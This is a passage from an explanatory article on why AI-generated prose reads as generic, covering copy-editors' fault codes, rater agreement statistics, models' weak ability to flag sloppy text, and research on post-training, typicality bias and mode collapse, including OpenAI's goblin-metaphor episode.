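| Information utility | Density | Many words with little content | A sentence about "today's fast-paced modern world" that could open any article |
| Information utility | Relevance | Content that does not serve the question or purpose | Advice on running a faster marathon that explains why running is healthy |
| Information quality | Factuality | False, misleading or invented claims | A study by a Harvard scientist who does not exist |
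| Information quality | Bias | A one-sided view, or no view where the piece needs one | A claim that a year's economic policies benefited everyone |
| Style quality | Structure | Repetition and formulaic patterns | "Success", "successfully" and "successful" in consecutive sentences |
| Style quality | Coherence | Poor organisation, or sentences that do not connect | Rising temperatures, then polar bears being mammals, then melting ice cream |
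| Style quality | Tone | Stiff, wordy or unnatural language for the occasion | A personal travel blog about "the aforementioned destination" |

Relevance came up most often in the survey, in nine of the 19 answers. Factual accuracy matters much more in this list than in the creative writers' list, since short stories aren't meant to report facts. Otherwise the two lists overlap a good deal. Shaib and colleagues matched clichés to tone, unnecessary exposition to density and repetition, and lack of specificity to relevance.

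Three of the five copy-editors, each with 15 to 30 years' experience, then marked the main set of texts, which consisted of news articles and answers to search queries. The articles averaged 871 words. Some were by journalists at publications such as *National Geographic*, and others were written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro from the real headlines. Some of the AI articles came from prompts with instructions to avoid the usual signs of AI writing. The answers averaged 55 words and were models' replies to real queries from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Each editor marked 71 articles and 41 answers, of which 45 articles and 10 answers were the same for all three.

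An editor first read the whole text and decided whether it was slop, then highlighted passages, called spans, and assigned one or more codes to each. Shaib and colleagues told the editors that a text is not slop merely because a machine seems to have written it, and that a text can contain sloppy passages without being slop overall.

All three editors marked some of the same passages. They thought a passage on how Roman physicians treated gladiators' wounds was irrelevant to its article, and they flagged a misattributed quotation in which a Princeton climate scientist compares climate change to steroids.

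Shaib and colleagues then used a statistical model and found that all seven codes made a verdict of slop more likely. Relevance was the strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 0.06, followed by density and tone at 0.05 each, but these numbers are too close to establish a firm order. The number of highlighted passages also correlated with the verdict, at 0.70 for news and 0.51 for answers.

In news, the editors' verdicts were associated with problems of coherence, tone, density, relevance and bias, while in the short answers, the strongest predictors were factual errors and poor structure. This is unsurprising, since people who type questions into a search engine mainly want correct replies, and 55 words leave little room for padding. The editors may also have found facts in long news articles hard to check, which would make factual errors there seem less important than they are.

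### One paragraph, marked and edited

The following paragraph is an invented example, not model output or an excerpt from either study. It packs in habits that the professionals often marked, so its faults are closer together than in most model prose. It responds to an imagined request for the opening of a short story about a ferryman's last day at work.

> (1) The morning air was thick with salt and memory as Tom Hallett stepped aboard the ferry for the last time. (2) For thirty-one years, the river had been more than a workplace; it had been a constant companion, a silent witness to the rhythms of his life. (3) He ran his hand along the worn wooden rail, feeling a mix of pride and sorrow. (4) The passengers seemed to sense the weight of the moment, their faces soft with unspoken understanding. (5) As the engine hummed to life, he realised that some journeys never truly end.

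A creative writer and a copy-editor might mark it like this, each using their own list:

| Line | Marked words | Creative writer | Copy-editor | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "thick with salt and memory" | Cliché | Tone | Thick air is a stock opening, and adding "memory" announces a mood before anything has happened. |
| 2 | "more than a workplace" to the end | Purple prose | Density | The only fact here is that Tom worked on the river for thirty-one years. |
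| 3 | "a mix of pride and sorrow" | Unnecessary exposition | Density | The hand on the rail already suggests a feeling, and the second half of the sentence names it. |
| 4 | "seemed to sense the weight of the moment" | Awkward phrasing | Coherence | Nothing explains how the passengers know that this is Tom's last day. |
| 4 | "unspoken understanding" | Lack of specificity | Density | No passenger says or does anything. |
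| 5 | "some journeys never truly end" | Cliché | Relevance | The moral would fit almost any story, and this journey does end. |

Several of these phrases come from the editing study. "Mix of" and "weight of" appeared often in the models' paragraphs, but seldom or never in the published ones. "Unspoken" appeared in about 15 per cent of the models' paragraphs. The writers edited phrases with the grammatical shape of "a mix of pride and" 54 per cent of the time. One of them also wrote to the researchers about "seem to". Writing teachers discourage it unless there is real doubt, so they would prefer "amplified" to "seemed to amplify". Line 2 also plays down one description to assert a grander one, a habit that is easier to judge across many texts.

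An editor who only cuts would be left with something like this:

> Tom Hallett stepped aboard the ferry for the last time. He had worked on the river for thirty-one years. He ran his hand along the rail.

This removes nearly all the marked faults, but the result is dull. The original has only three or four facts, and the decoration hid how few there were. To improve it further, the editor has to invent something:

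> Tom Hallett had worked the ferry for thirty-one years, and on his last morning he checked the rail for splinters, as he always did. Nobody had told the passengers he was leaving. When a woman with a bicycle asked whether he would be running on Monday, he said the ferry would.

This version is about half as long as the original and contains more events. It doesn't name Tom's feelings, but a reader can infer them from the reply to the woman with the bicycle. Another editor might keep the river and drop the bicycle, which would be just as defensible. In a news feature, the editor couldn't invent the woman and would have to call Tom to ask what happened.

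Having to supply this missing material may be why some editors find AI text so frustrating. The editor Eve Fairbanks, quoted in the Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post *The LLM Style*, calls AI writing "almost impossible to edit" because every element is equally off, from the word choices to the argument. She compares the job to operating on a body in which every organ is damaged, with nowhere to begin.

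Fairbanks asked ChatGPT whether it could savage a bad argument, and it replied that it could dismiss things such as market delusions in "a little tech-futurist hat". When Fairbanks asked why the hat was little, ChatGPT answered that a little hat was funnier and added a raccoon with a conference badge. Fairbanks asked why a raccoon, and ChatGPT compared raccoons with frogs. Each sentence was grammatical, but Fairbanks could find no reasoning behind the choice of words. A human writer can often tell an editor what an odd phrase was meant to do, which helps the editor fix it.

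The blogger thinks the exercise works well enough, but doubts that AI writing looks uncanny to people who don't work much with text. The results from ordinary readers in the blind tests support that doubt.

Fairbanks' claim that there is nowhere to begin is too strong for single paragraphs, since the 18 writers repaired more than a thousand of them. But some of the writers told the researchers that AI text often needed more editing than human writing, mainly to remove strange metaphors, needlessly complex words and an impersonal tone. They also said the work was so repetitive that it made them feel robotic. Fairbanks is talking about whole articles, where the reasoning may be missing, and Chakrabarty and colleagues concede that editing paragraph by paragraph may miss faults of structure and theme.

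### Are the experts only voicing their taste?

In the ferry example, the two professionals object to the same words for different reasons, and this happened in the editing study too. Three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, averaging 9.4, 6.0 and 6.3 edits per paragraph. In one paragraph, all three picked out "the numbers glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". Two called it a cliché and the third called it unnecessary exposition. One had the numbers simply "stared back", another had them "barreling over one another", and the third deleted the phrase.

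All three professionals agreed that something was wrong with that phrase, which suggests they were not only expressing their taste, even though they disagreed on what to call the fault and how to fix it. Shaib and colleagues measured agreement on which passages are bad and on whether a whole text is slop, and got very different results for the two.

For passages, they measured agreement as the share of one editor's highlighted characters that a second editor also highlighted. The three pairs of editors scored 0.80, 0.64 and 0.67. The three creative writers had scored 0.57 on a similar measure. These figures look high, since each editor could mark any words in an article of nearly 900.

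These figures are probably too high, however. The measure does not correct for chance overlap, and it gives a perfect score of 1 when neither editor marks anything. Shaib and colleagues report the overlap for articles at the paragraph level, and many paragraphs may have had no marks. Suppose two editors each mark one passage in a 20-paragraph article, in different paragraphs. If each paragraph gets its own score, 18 score 1 and two score 0, for an average of 0.90, although the editors marked none of the same text.

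The two editors with the highest overlap, 0.80, marked the fewest passages, about six and four per news article, while the third marked more than twelve. Some of that overlap may therefore reflect agreement about what to leave unmarked, which is weaker evidence that experts see the same faults.

For the verdict on whole texts, Shaib and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, a version for two judges of the statistic used in the imitation experiment:

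κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often two editors agree, and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. On average, the editors called 36 per cent of texts slop. Two editors who each gave that label to 36 per cent of texts at random would both use it on 13 per cent (0.36 × 0.36) and both withhold it from 41 per cent (0.64 × 0.64), so they would agree on 54 per cent. If they agree exactly that often, kappa is 0. The three pairs of editors had kappas of −0.12, 0.11 and 0.01.

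Kappa can be misleadingly low when a label is rare. If editors apply a label to only 5 per cent of texts, they will agree on about 90 per cent by chance, because they nearly always say no. If they agree on 93 per cent, kappa is only about 0.26, whereas it would be 0.86 for a label that applies to half the texts. Kappa was misleadingly low for density problems, which two of the editors marked in only about 7 per cent of the texts they shared. They agreed almost every time, but their kappa was just 0.37. Gwet's AC₁, which is less sensitive to rare labels, was 0.94 for the same judgments.

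However, the rarity of the slop label explains little of the low agreement on whole texts. Using the label 36 per cent of the time raises chance agreement only from 50 to 54 per cent, and the AC₁ figures were just 0.07, 0.21 and 0.16. If each pair used the label at about the average rate, they agreed on roughly 50 to 57 per cent of texts, close to what chance would produce.

These scores should be read cautiously, because the three editors had only 55 texts in common and each kappa could be wrong by about 0.3 in either direction. The editors agreed more on the news articles alone, where one pair reached an AC₁ of 0.42, though another reached only 0.12. Perhaps they shared an idea of what a good news article looks like, but not of when a 55-word answer is slop.

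Readers can agree about a text's faults and still disagree about the verdict, because they differ in how many faults they tolerate and which ones matter most to them. An editor who routinely marks twelve passages in an article is unlikely to judge one harshly for having twelve marks. For news, the first editor's verdicts were associated with problems of density, relevance, factuality and bias. Only density clearly predicted the second editor's verdicts, and no type of fault clearly predicted the third's.

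The editors also agreed on some faults more than on others. Their agreement on whether a text contained a given fault (AC₁) was 0.75 for factuality, 0.73 for bias, 0.55 for density and 0.51 for coherence, but only 0.24 for relevance and tone, and 0.15 for structure. Relevance and tone were among the strongest predictors of a slop verdict. The sceptic's objection is strongest here, because the verdict depends heavily on judgments that the editors agreed on little.

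Experts disagree less when they compare texts than when they judge one by itself. The trained writers in the imitation experiment agreed fairly often on the better of two excerpts. In the editing study, 12 of the writers ranked versions of 200 paragraphs they had not worked on, with three writers judging each paragraph. They were not told how the versions differed. The professionally edited version came first in 65 per cent of the rankings, and the untouched model version came last in 60 per cent. A version edited by a model usually came in between.

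Other writers preferred the edits too often for them to be personal whims, but the edits could still reflect a taste learned in the same classrooms. Experts may also judge by different standards from the ones they profess. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of their judges after the imitation experiment. One, who had just learned of preferring an AI excerpt, admitted to "looking primarily for just readability" and worried about having chosen the easier text over the more unusual one.

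Readers can reasonably give more weight to an expert's specific complaint than to the same expert's overall verdict, because anyone can check whether a sentence repeats the one before or whether a quotation is genuine, while the judgment that those faults make the whole text slop depends much more on who is reading.

### Whether language models can find the faults

If a model could mark the same faults as an editor, developers could check millions of texts cheaply. Shaib and colleagues gave three models their guide and prompted them to judge whether each text was slop. GPT-5 labelled 8 per cent of the texts as slop, o3-mini 7 per cent and DeepSeek-V3 3 per cent, while the human editors labelled about 34 per cent.

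Only 38 per cent of the texts GPT-5 flagged were ones the editors had called slop, compared with about 34 per cent for random choices. It found only 12 per cent of the texts the editors had flagged. The editors barely agreed with one another, so no model could have matched them all, which partly explains the low agreement. Their disagreement does less to explain the low rate of 8 per cent.

GPT-5 also did poorly at finding the passages editors had marked. About 14 per cent of the text it highlighted matched the editors' highlights, and it found about 11 per cent of the text they had highlighted. Giving it up to five examples of marked text made little difference. Qwen-7B, a much smaller model that Shaib and colleagues trained on marked texts, scored about 30 per cent on both measures.

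Shaib and colleagues then asked GPT-5 about one code at a time. It now highlighted something in 80 per cent of the news articles, compared with 82 per cent for the human editors. The researchers conclude that GPT-5 largely agrees with people about which articles contain sloppy passages. The evidence for this is weak. Because the editors marked 82 per cent of the articles, a program that picked articles at random would be right about 82 per cent of them, and GPT-5 was right 81 per cent of the time.

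The results for individual codes give further reason for doubt. GPT-5 marked density problems in every article and bias in 91 per cent, while the human editors marked them in 32 and 14 per cent respectively. It highlighted 374 passages to the editors' 135, and its highlights were about half as long. GPT-5 classified almost no texts as slop, but when prompted to look for a particular fault, it marked that fault in almost every text.

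Simpler programs did a little better than chance. One that used only grammatical features, such as the length of noun phrases and the depth of nested clauses, told a slop text from another text about 68 per cent of the time. A scoring model that other researchers had trained on expert edits correlated at only 0.25 with the editors' verdicts on news.

A model's marks can be useful even when they differ from an editor's. In the editing study, either writers or the models picked out faulty passages in the models' own paragraphs, and the models rewrote them. Other writers gave both kinds of rewrite the same average rank, 1.99 out of 3, so the models had apparently picked passages that were just as worth changing.

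The newest model in these tests, GPT-5, came out in 2025. Its successors are much better at the related task of telling whether a person or a machine wrote a text, and according to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), current models can do this from a single text. Finding faults is a separate skill in models, as it is in people. The copy-editors marked passages in articles by human journalists, and correctly identifying such an article as human-written doesn't show whether it is padded or off the point.

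## How training makes a model's prose generic

The 18 writers who edited more than a thousand machine-written paragraphs corrected the same faults, in similar proportions, in text from three companies' models. The cause is therefore probably something the companies share, and the obvious candidate is post-training, which all of them use.

Post-training makes a model's stories better but more alike. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) had versions of OLMo 3 write 16 stories for each prompt. OLMo 3 is an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data and a copy of the model from each stage of training. A language model judge chose the finished assistants' stories over those of the base model, the version before post-training, more than 97 per cent of the time. But on a measure of how many distinct texts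 a batch contains, the base model's 16 stories counted as about 6.9 and each assistant's as about 2.6. Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse, after the statistical term for the most common value in a set.

### A bonus for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that mode collapse arises because the people who compare answers for preference training favour familiar text even when it is no better, a habit they call typicality bias. They cite psychological research showing that people come to like what they encounter often and tend to judge text truer and better when it is easy to process.

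Suppose a rater compares two endings to a story about a soldier's return. In one, his old dog recognises him. In the other, his wife has rented his room to a dentist. Even if the rater thinks the endings are equally good, they will choose the one with the dog slightly more often because it is familiar.

Zhang and colleagues write the score that such choices imply as

r(y) = q(y) + α log p(y) + ε

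Here y is one possible answer to a prompt, q(y) is its real quality, p(y) is the probability a base model assigns to it, and α is the strength of the bias. Because a base model learns from a vast amount of text, p(y) is a reasonable stand-in for how typical an answer is. The noise, ε, depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every answer to that prompt.

The logarithm of a probability is negative and falls as the text gets rarer, so the bonus for typical writing works as a penalty on unusual writing. With α at 1, an ending with a probability of 0.5 loses 0.69 points, and one with a probability of 0.2 loses 1.61.

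### How the bonus narrows the output

Preference training doesn't simply maximise the score. It also penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. For a single prompt, it looks for the new probabilities π(y) that maximise

Σ π(y) × [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / p(y) ) ]

The sum runs over all possible answers, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

To solve this, imagine moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another. At the best solution, no such move can raise the total, so the gain from a little extra probability must be the same for every answer. Apart from a constant, that gain is r(y) − β log( π(y) / p(y) ). Setting it to one value for all answers and rearranging gives

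π(y) ∝ p(y) × exp( r(y) / β )

where ∝ means "in proportion to". Each answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score.

Now replace r(y) with the biased score. The noise multiplies every answer by the same amount, so it drops out. The bonus becomes exp( α log p(y) / β ), which is p(y) raised to the power α/β, and this combines with the p(y) already in the formula:

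π(y) ∝ p(y)^γ × exp( q(y) / β ), where γ = 1 + α/β

If raters have no bias, γ is 1 and equally good answers keep their original shares. Any positive bias raises γ above 1, which makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer.

Suppose a story has three equally good endings, to which the base model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α equals β, so the power is 2. Squaring each probability and dividing it by the sum of the squares, 0.38, gives new probabilities that add up to 1.

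| Ending | Before training | Squared | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog recognises the soldier | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| The house is empty | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| His wife has let his room to a dentist | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

With a power of 4, the dog ending would have a probability of 0.87 and the dentist ending 0.02. The endings are equally good, so someone who reads one story loses nothing, but someone who reads a hundred sees the dog ending far more often.

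The bias also means that an unusual ending has to be better to become as likely as a common one. The dentist becomes as likely as the dog only if its real quality is higher by (α + β) × log(0.5/0.2). When α equals β, that is twice the lead it would need if raters were unbiased.

The narrowing is worst where many answers are about equally good, as in fiction. An arithmetic question has one right answer, and its advantage in quality easily outweighs a small bonus for familiarity. But when dozens of openings would suit a story equally well, that bonus favors the most typical one. *Verbalized Sampling* gives the example of a model that answers five requests for a coffee joke with the same pun about a mugging.

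According to this argument, the fault lies in the data rather than the algorithm, because a scoring model that predicted the raters' choices perfectly would also reproduce their bias. Other researchers blame the method, for instance because it reduces the tastes of very different people to a single score, and both explanations could be right.

### Do raters really favour the familiar?

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on HelpSteer, a public collection of answers that people rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating. They used two large base models to calculate how probable each answer was, averaged over its tokens.

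Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other, both far from zero. Raters were 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to prefer an answer that was one standard deviation more probable than the alternative than an answer that was one standard deviation less probable.

The test's main weakness is that it uses correctness as a stand-in for quality. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, organisation or completeness, and a base model probably gives clear prose a higher probability than muddled prose. Some of what the test counts as typicality bias may therefore be a sensible preference for better writing. The problem would be greater for fiction, where correctness hardly applies.

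The estimates of α are also hard to use in the formula. The derivation uses the log-probability of a whole text, while the test uses the average per token, so 0.57 cannot simply replace α in 1 + α/β. The test supports the direction of the effect but doesn't show whether the power in practice is 1.01 or 4.

Zhang and colleagues also checked how often five base models gave the higher probability to the answer that raters preferred, across four collections of ratings. The models did so in 52 to 62 per cent of pairs, where chance would give 50. The effect is modest, and GPT-4 did the rating in one of the collections, so not all of the evidence reflects human preferences.

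### Writers that change and judges that don't

If training on raters' choices gives a model their taste for the familiar, the model might also favor familiar writing when it judges other texts. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* on two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They had the base model and every later version in each family write short stories and judge pairs of them.

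They measured predictability with a surprise score. A second language model, called the reader, goes through a story one token at a time and assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The surprise at that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, in units called nats, and the story's score is the average over its n tokens:

surprise = −(1/n) × Σ log P(token, given the prompt and all earlier tokens)

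If a reader gives "on" a probability of 0.9 after "She put the kettle", the surprise when "on" appears is 0.11 nats. If the next word is "away", which the reader gave a probability of 0.02, the surprise is 3.91 nats. Prose with a low average surprise per word is predictable.

The score can be misleading for very short texts. The first words of any story are hard to predict, and a very short one has few later words to bring down the average. One model's entire story was "Silence", which scored 6.2 nats per token. Nik Khah and Bahreini solved this by putting the writing prompt in front of each story, which made the opening easier to predict, and scoring only the story's own tokens.

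Each version wrote 20 stories for each of ten prompts, such as one about the last phone call ever made. In the table, the outside reader is the other family's base model. The last column is the score from the fully trained model in the writer's own family minus the score from that family's base model, so a negative figure means that training made that kind of story more predictable to the family's own model.

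| Writer | Surprise to an outside reader | Trained reader minus base reader |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base model | 1.915 nats | +0.434 |
| OLMo-2, after supervised fine-tuning | 9.2% lower | −0.121 |
| OLMo-2, after DPO | 7.0% lower | −0.567 |
| OLMo-2, final version | 7.7% lower | −0.581 |
| Zephyr, base model | 2.105 nats | +0.243 |
| Zephyr, after supervised fine-tuning | 24.9% lower | −0.139 |
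| Zephyr, after DPO (final version) | 24.0% lower | −0.325 |

A drop from 2.105 to 1.581 nats means that the geometric mean probability of the next token rose from about 12 to 21 per cent. For OLMo-2, it rose from about 15 to 18 per cent after fine-tuning.

For an outside reader, nearly all the change came with supervised fine-tuning, and DPO slightly reversed it. Within each family, however, the stories kept getting more predictable to the trained model through DPO. This measure exaggerates the difference between the first and last versions, because a model gives high probabilities to its own writing and the two models used for scoring also wrote the first and last sets of stories. The middle versions mostly avoid this problem, and the order from base to fine-tuning to DPO held for all ten prompts in both families.

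Part of the change is a shared chatbot style. When Nik Khah and Bahreini repeated the comparison with models from the other family as readers, the two sets of results correlated at 0.68 for OLMo-2's stories and 0.80 for Zephyr's. So although separate teams trained the two families, both learned to predict largely the same sort of prose.

Each version then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Base models can't reliably follow instructions, so Nik Khah and Bahreini gave each judge the two stories followed by an unfinished sentence about which was better, and recorded the probability that the next token was A or B. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, then fitted the equation

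probability of choosing x = a + b × (surprise of x − surprise of y) + c × (difference in log length)

A negative b means the judge leans towards the more predictable story. If training taught the judge to favour predictable writing, b should become more negative with each training stage.

The lean towards the more predictable story barely changed. OLMo-2's b was −0.057 for the base model and −0.069 for the final version. For a typical pair of stories, which differed by 0.40 nats, that increased the lean from about 2.3 to 2.8 percentage points. Zephyr's b moved the other way, from +0.024 to +0.076. With only ten prompts, the study could have missed small changes, but Nik Khah and Bahreini estimate that the lean could have grown by at most about 2.7 points on an average pair and 5 on the pair that differed most.

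Training did change how the judges assessed creativity. When asked which story was more creative, both base models nearly always chose a real story over the same words in random order. Every trained version failed this check, and the fine-tuned Zephyr chose the scrambled words 87 per cent of the time. All of them passed when asked which story was better.

The judging result is also weakened by the fact that each pair matched stories from different stages of training. Later stories were more predictable, so a judge that favoured later stories would also appear to favour predictability. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to fix this by having the finished Zephyr model write pairs that differed only in predictability. When asked for an improbable story, the model wrote about apocalypses and hidden rooms, which the outside reader found no harder to predict. Raising the randomness of word choice did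 make the stories less predictable, but it made some of them incoherent. In one, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, has not existed for centuries.

They also compared matched pairs of ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability, and some of the less predictable ones were incoherent too. The two researchers rated eight pairs without knowing which story was more predictable, and preferred the more predictable one in six. Eight pairs is a tiny sample, but the result strengthens the objection to the HelpSteer test, because raters who choose the more predictable text may often be choosing the text that makes sense.

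The judging result doesn't refute typicality bias. The formula predicts that a model trained on biased choices will narrow its output, and both model families did so. It doesn't require the model's preferences as a judge to change too. The result is evidence against the simple view that a model learns its raters' preferences and then applies them to everything it reads. The models had only 7 billion parameters each, so larger ones might behave differently, and the researchers cut the stories off at 220 tokens.

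### Where the variety goes

The typicality argument applies only to preference training, but the outside reader's scores changed almost entirely during supervised fine-tuning. Karouzos and colleagues looked directly for the stage where variety is lost, testing 13 versions of OLMo 3 on 15 kinds of task, including summaries, code and stories. They measured how much a model's 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. The table shows how much this variety changed on average at each training stage, as a share of the base model's.

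| Version of OLMo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before it answers | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero, which skips the first two stages | none | none | −7% | 93% |

This reinforcement learning differs from RLHF because it mostly rewards correct answers to checkable problems. RL-Zero kept nearly all the base model's variety in stories, but its stories won only about half of their comparisons with the base model's. On this evidence, keeping the variety also meant giving up the improvement in quality.

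Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training, so Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between them to the data. Think learned from about 2.3 million answers written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct learned from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. Karouzos and colleagues also found that stopping Think from reasoning before it answered did not restore the variety, which suggests that the loss comes from what the model learned.

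Instruct's fine-tuning, however, began from the fine-tuned Think model, so the 38 per cent loss is what remained after new data had restored some variety. Some of the loss is also desirable, because a model becomes less varied when it stops giving wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38 per cent of the drop remained on one programming test and 83 per cent on a test of following instructions. Nobody can make the same calculation for stories, because there is no list of correct ones.

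Training narrowed the model's content more than its vocabulary. On the story prompts, Think told much the same story in many different wordings. It scored 0.80 on a measure of varied wording, up from 0.23 for the base model, but 0.20 on a measure of varied meaning, down from 0.54.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, also blame supervised fine-tuning. They asked models of many sizes for stories beginning "Once upon a time" and used another model to label each story's main character, location, genre and other features. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but the reverse was true of assistants. Springer and colleagues think this is because larger models fit their fine-tuning data more closely, and those data are much narrower than web text. In their own fine-tuning runs, the models that fitted the data best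 were the least varied, and adding more examples reduced variety further.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found that fine-tuning can push diversity either way. They measured the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical, which for exact matches is

C = Σ p(y)²

In the example of the three endings, C is 0.38 before preference training and 0.50 afterwards. Dividing 1 by C gives the number of equally likely endings that would produce the same amount of repetition, and this number falls from 2.6 to 2. Skobelev and colleagues divide a model's C by that of the people or texts it is meant to imitate. A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself too much, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied.

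They show mathematically that fine-tuning on a limited sample can leave the ratio on either side of 1. The model repeats itself more than the target if its errors add probability to answers already common in the target, and it can become more varied if they take probability away from those answers. They also prove that the gap in C is at most the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the target's. If the divergence is 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1, so a model that learns its target closely enough must also come close to its diversity.

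To test this, they fine-tuned four small assistants on people's answers to three large social surveys. Three of the four started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and with enough data all four came close to 1. On solutions to programming problems, the ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64, and fine-tuning moved them towards 1.

These findings fit those of Springer and colleagues if the effect of training depends on what the model is trained to imitate. A model that learns from a varied population becomes more like that population, while one that learns from a narrow set of polished replies becomes narrow. Surveys and code are very different from prose, but the same reasoning would explain why GPT-4o lost many of its clichés when Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned it on a single novelist's complete works.

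Preference training can also affect a new model during fine-tuning, because developers use answers from preference-trained models such as GPT-4 as fine-tuning examples. By imitating those answers, the new model can inherit the older model's typicality bias before raters have compared any of its own. Nobody has measured how much of the loss of variety during fine-tuning arises this way.

### Why a rare story can become the usual one

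Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, found evidence against the idea that models write generic fiction because they copy the most common stories in their training data. They gave four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute five versions of a request for a story, such as "Tell me a story", and collected 20,000 replies. Of these stories, 88.3 per cent contained at least one of just 11 words, which included "Elias", "clockmaker" and "lighthouse".

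Hamilton and Mimno then searched for those words in texts a model might have learned them from. "Elias" appeared about 900 times as often in the machine stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. The words were rare in the web pages and books used to train OLMo 3, and still fairly rare in the fiction among them.

The 11 words were rarer in OLMo 3's post-training data as a whole than in the novels. They were more concentrated in the 78,958 stories within those data than in any other source that Hamilton and Mimno searched, but not by enough to explain the result. Only 3,053 of those stories, just under 4 per cent, contained any of the words. Fewer still were about lighthouse keepers called Elias, because the list includes ordinary words such as "baker" and "mayor". "Lighthouse" occurred about 10 times per million words in the post-training stories, compared with about 3,000 times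 per million in the models' own stories.

Stories with these words made up 3.0 per cent of the stories used in supervised fine-tuning, 8.0 per cent of those in the preference data and 10.9 per cent of those in the reinforcement learning data. Hamilton and Mimno concluded that a powerful training method can give a small set of examples a disproportionate effect.

The formula with the power γ shows how that could happen, since the most common pattern can still be rare. Suppose 3 per cent of stories follow one pattern and the other 97 per cent are spread evenly over 97 patterns, at 1 per cent each. If γ is 2, the leading pattern's share rises to 8 per cent. If γ is 5, it rises to 71 per cent, so the model usually produces a pattern that most readers of the data would hardly notice.

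This arithmetic is only an illustration, because the real alternatives are less evenly spread. Much of the fiction in OLMo 3's post-training data is fan fiction about characters from Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, and some is sexual or crude. Most of it comes from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, in which people had asked for such stories. Hamilton and Mimno speculate, but haven't tested, that later training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult material, which would leave few alternatives to the harmless lighthouse keeper. They could examine only OLMo 3's data because the other three developers don't publish theirs.

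### A reward for goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the company's models picked up the habit of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's replies rose by 175 per cent.

OpenAI traced much of the increase in goblin mentions to an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which the model was instructed to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy replies made up 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. In 76.2 per cent of the data sets that OpenAI checked, a training reward designed to encourage the personality had given higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to other answers to the same problem.

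The habit then spread to replies without the Nerdy setting. Training changes the whole model, so a rewarded habit can turn up in unrelated conversations. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop, in which developers reuse a model's answers as fine-tuning examples and teach the next model the same habit. Staff found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related habits. The raccoon with a conference badge that ChatGPT offered the editor Eve Fairbanks may have come from the same source.

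Mentions of goblins are not typical of prose, so typicality bias alone does not explain this episode. The episode shows that a reward can also make an odd phrase generic by favouring it slightly but often. Readers would then object to the phrase for the same reason that they object to a cliché.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training, so OpenAI gave it an instruction about goblins in Codex, its programming tool.

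### What developers choose to work on

AI companies also have to decide how much effort to put into their models' prose. At a meeting with software developers on 26 January 2026, someone asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was unwieldy and hard to read compared with GPT-4.5's. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* quotes his reply: "I think we just screwed that up." He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that because its capacity was limited, it sometimes neglected one thing to work on another. He hoped that later versions of GPT-5 would write much better than GPT-4.5.

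Altman's admission that GPT-5.2 wrote worse than GPT-4.5 makes it harder to treat generic prose as an unavoidable result of post-training, because both models were assistants and OpenAI had promoted GPT-4.5 partly for its writing. The admission is still weak evidence about the cause. Altman didn't say which part of the training had made the prose worse, and the complaint was more about clumsiness than sameness.

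In *GPT-5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI presented its March update as a stronger writing partner, promised fewer "unnecessary proclamations" and less moralising, and compared two poems about a Philadelphia postman's last day. In GPT-5.2 Instant's poem, the postman trembles "from the tenderness of leaving", which states the emotion outright. In GPT-5.3 Instant's, he has carried court summonses and postcards of beaches he never saw, and he passes a stoop with a chipped blue rail. The creative writers had added similar details when they edited machine prose. But some old habits remain in the newer poem, where a dog waits "as if guarding a secret" and the closing mailbox sounds "like something gentle ending".

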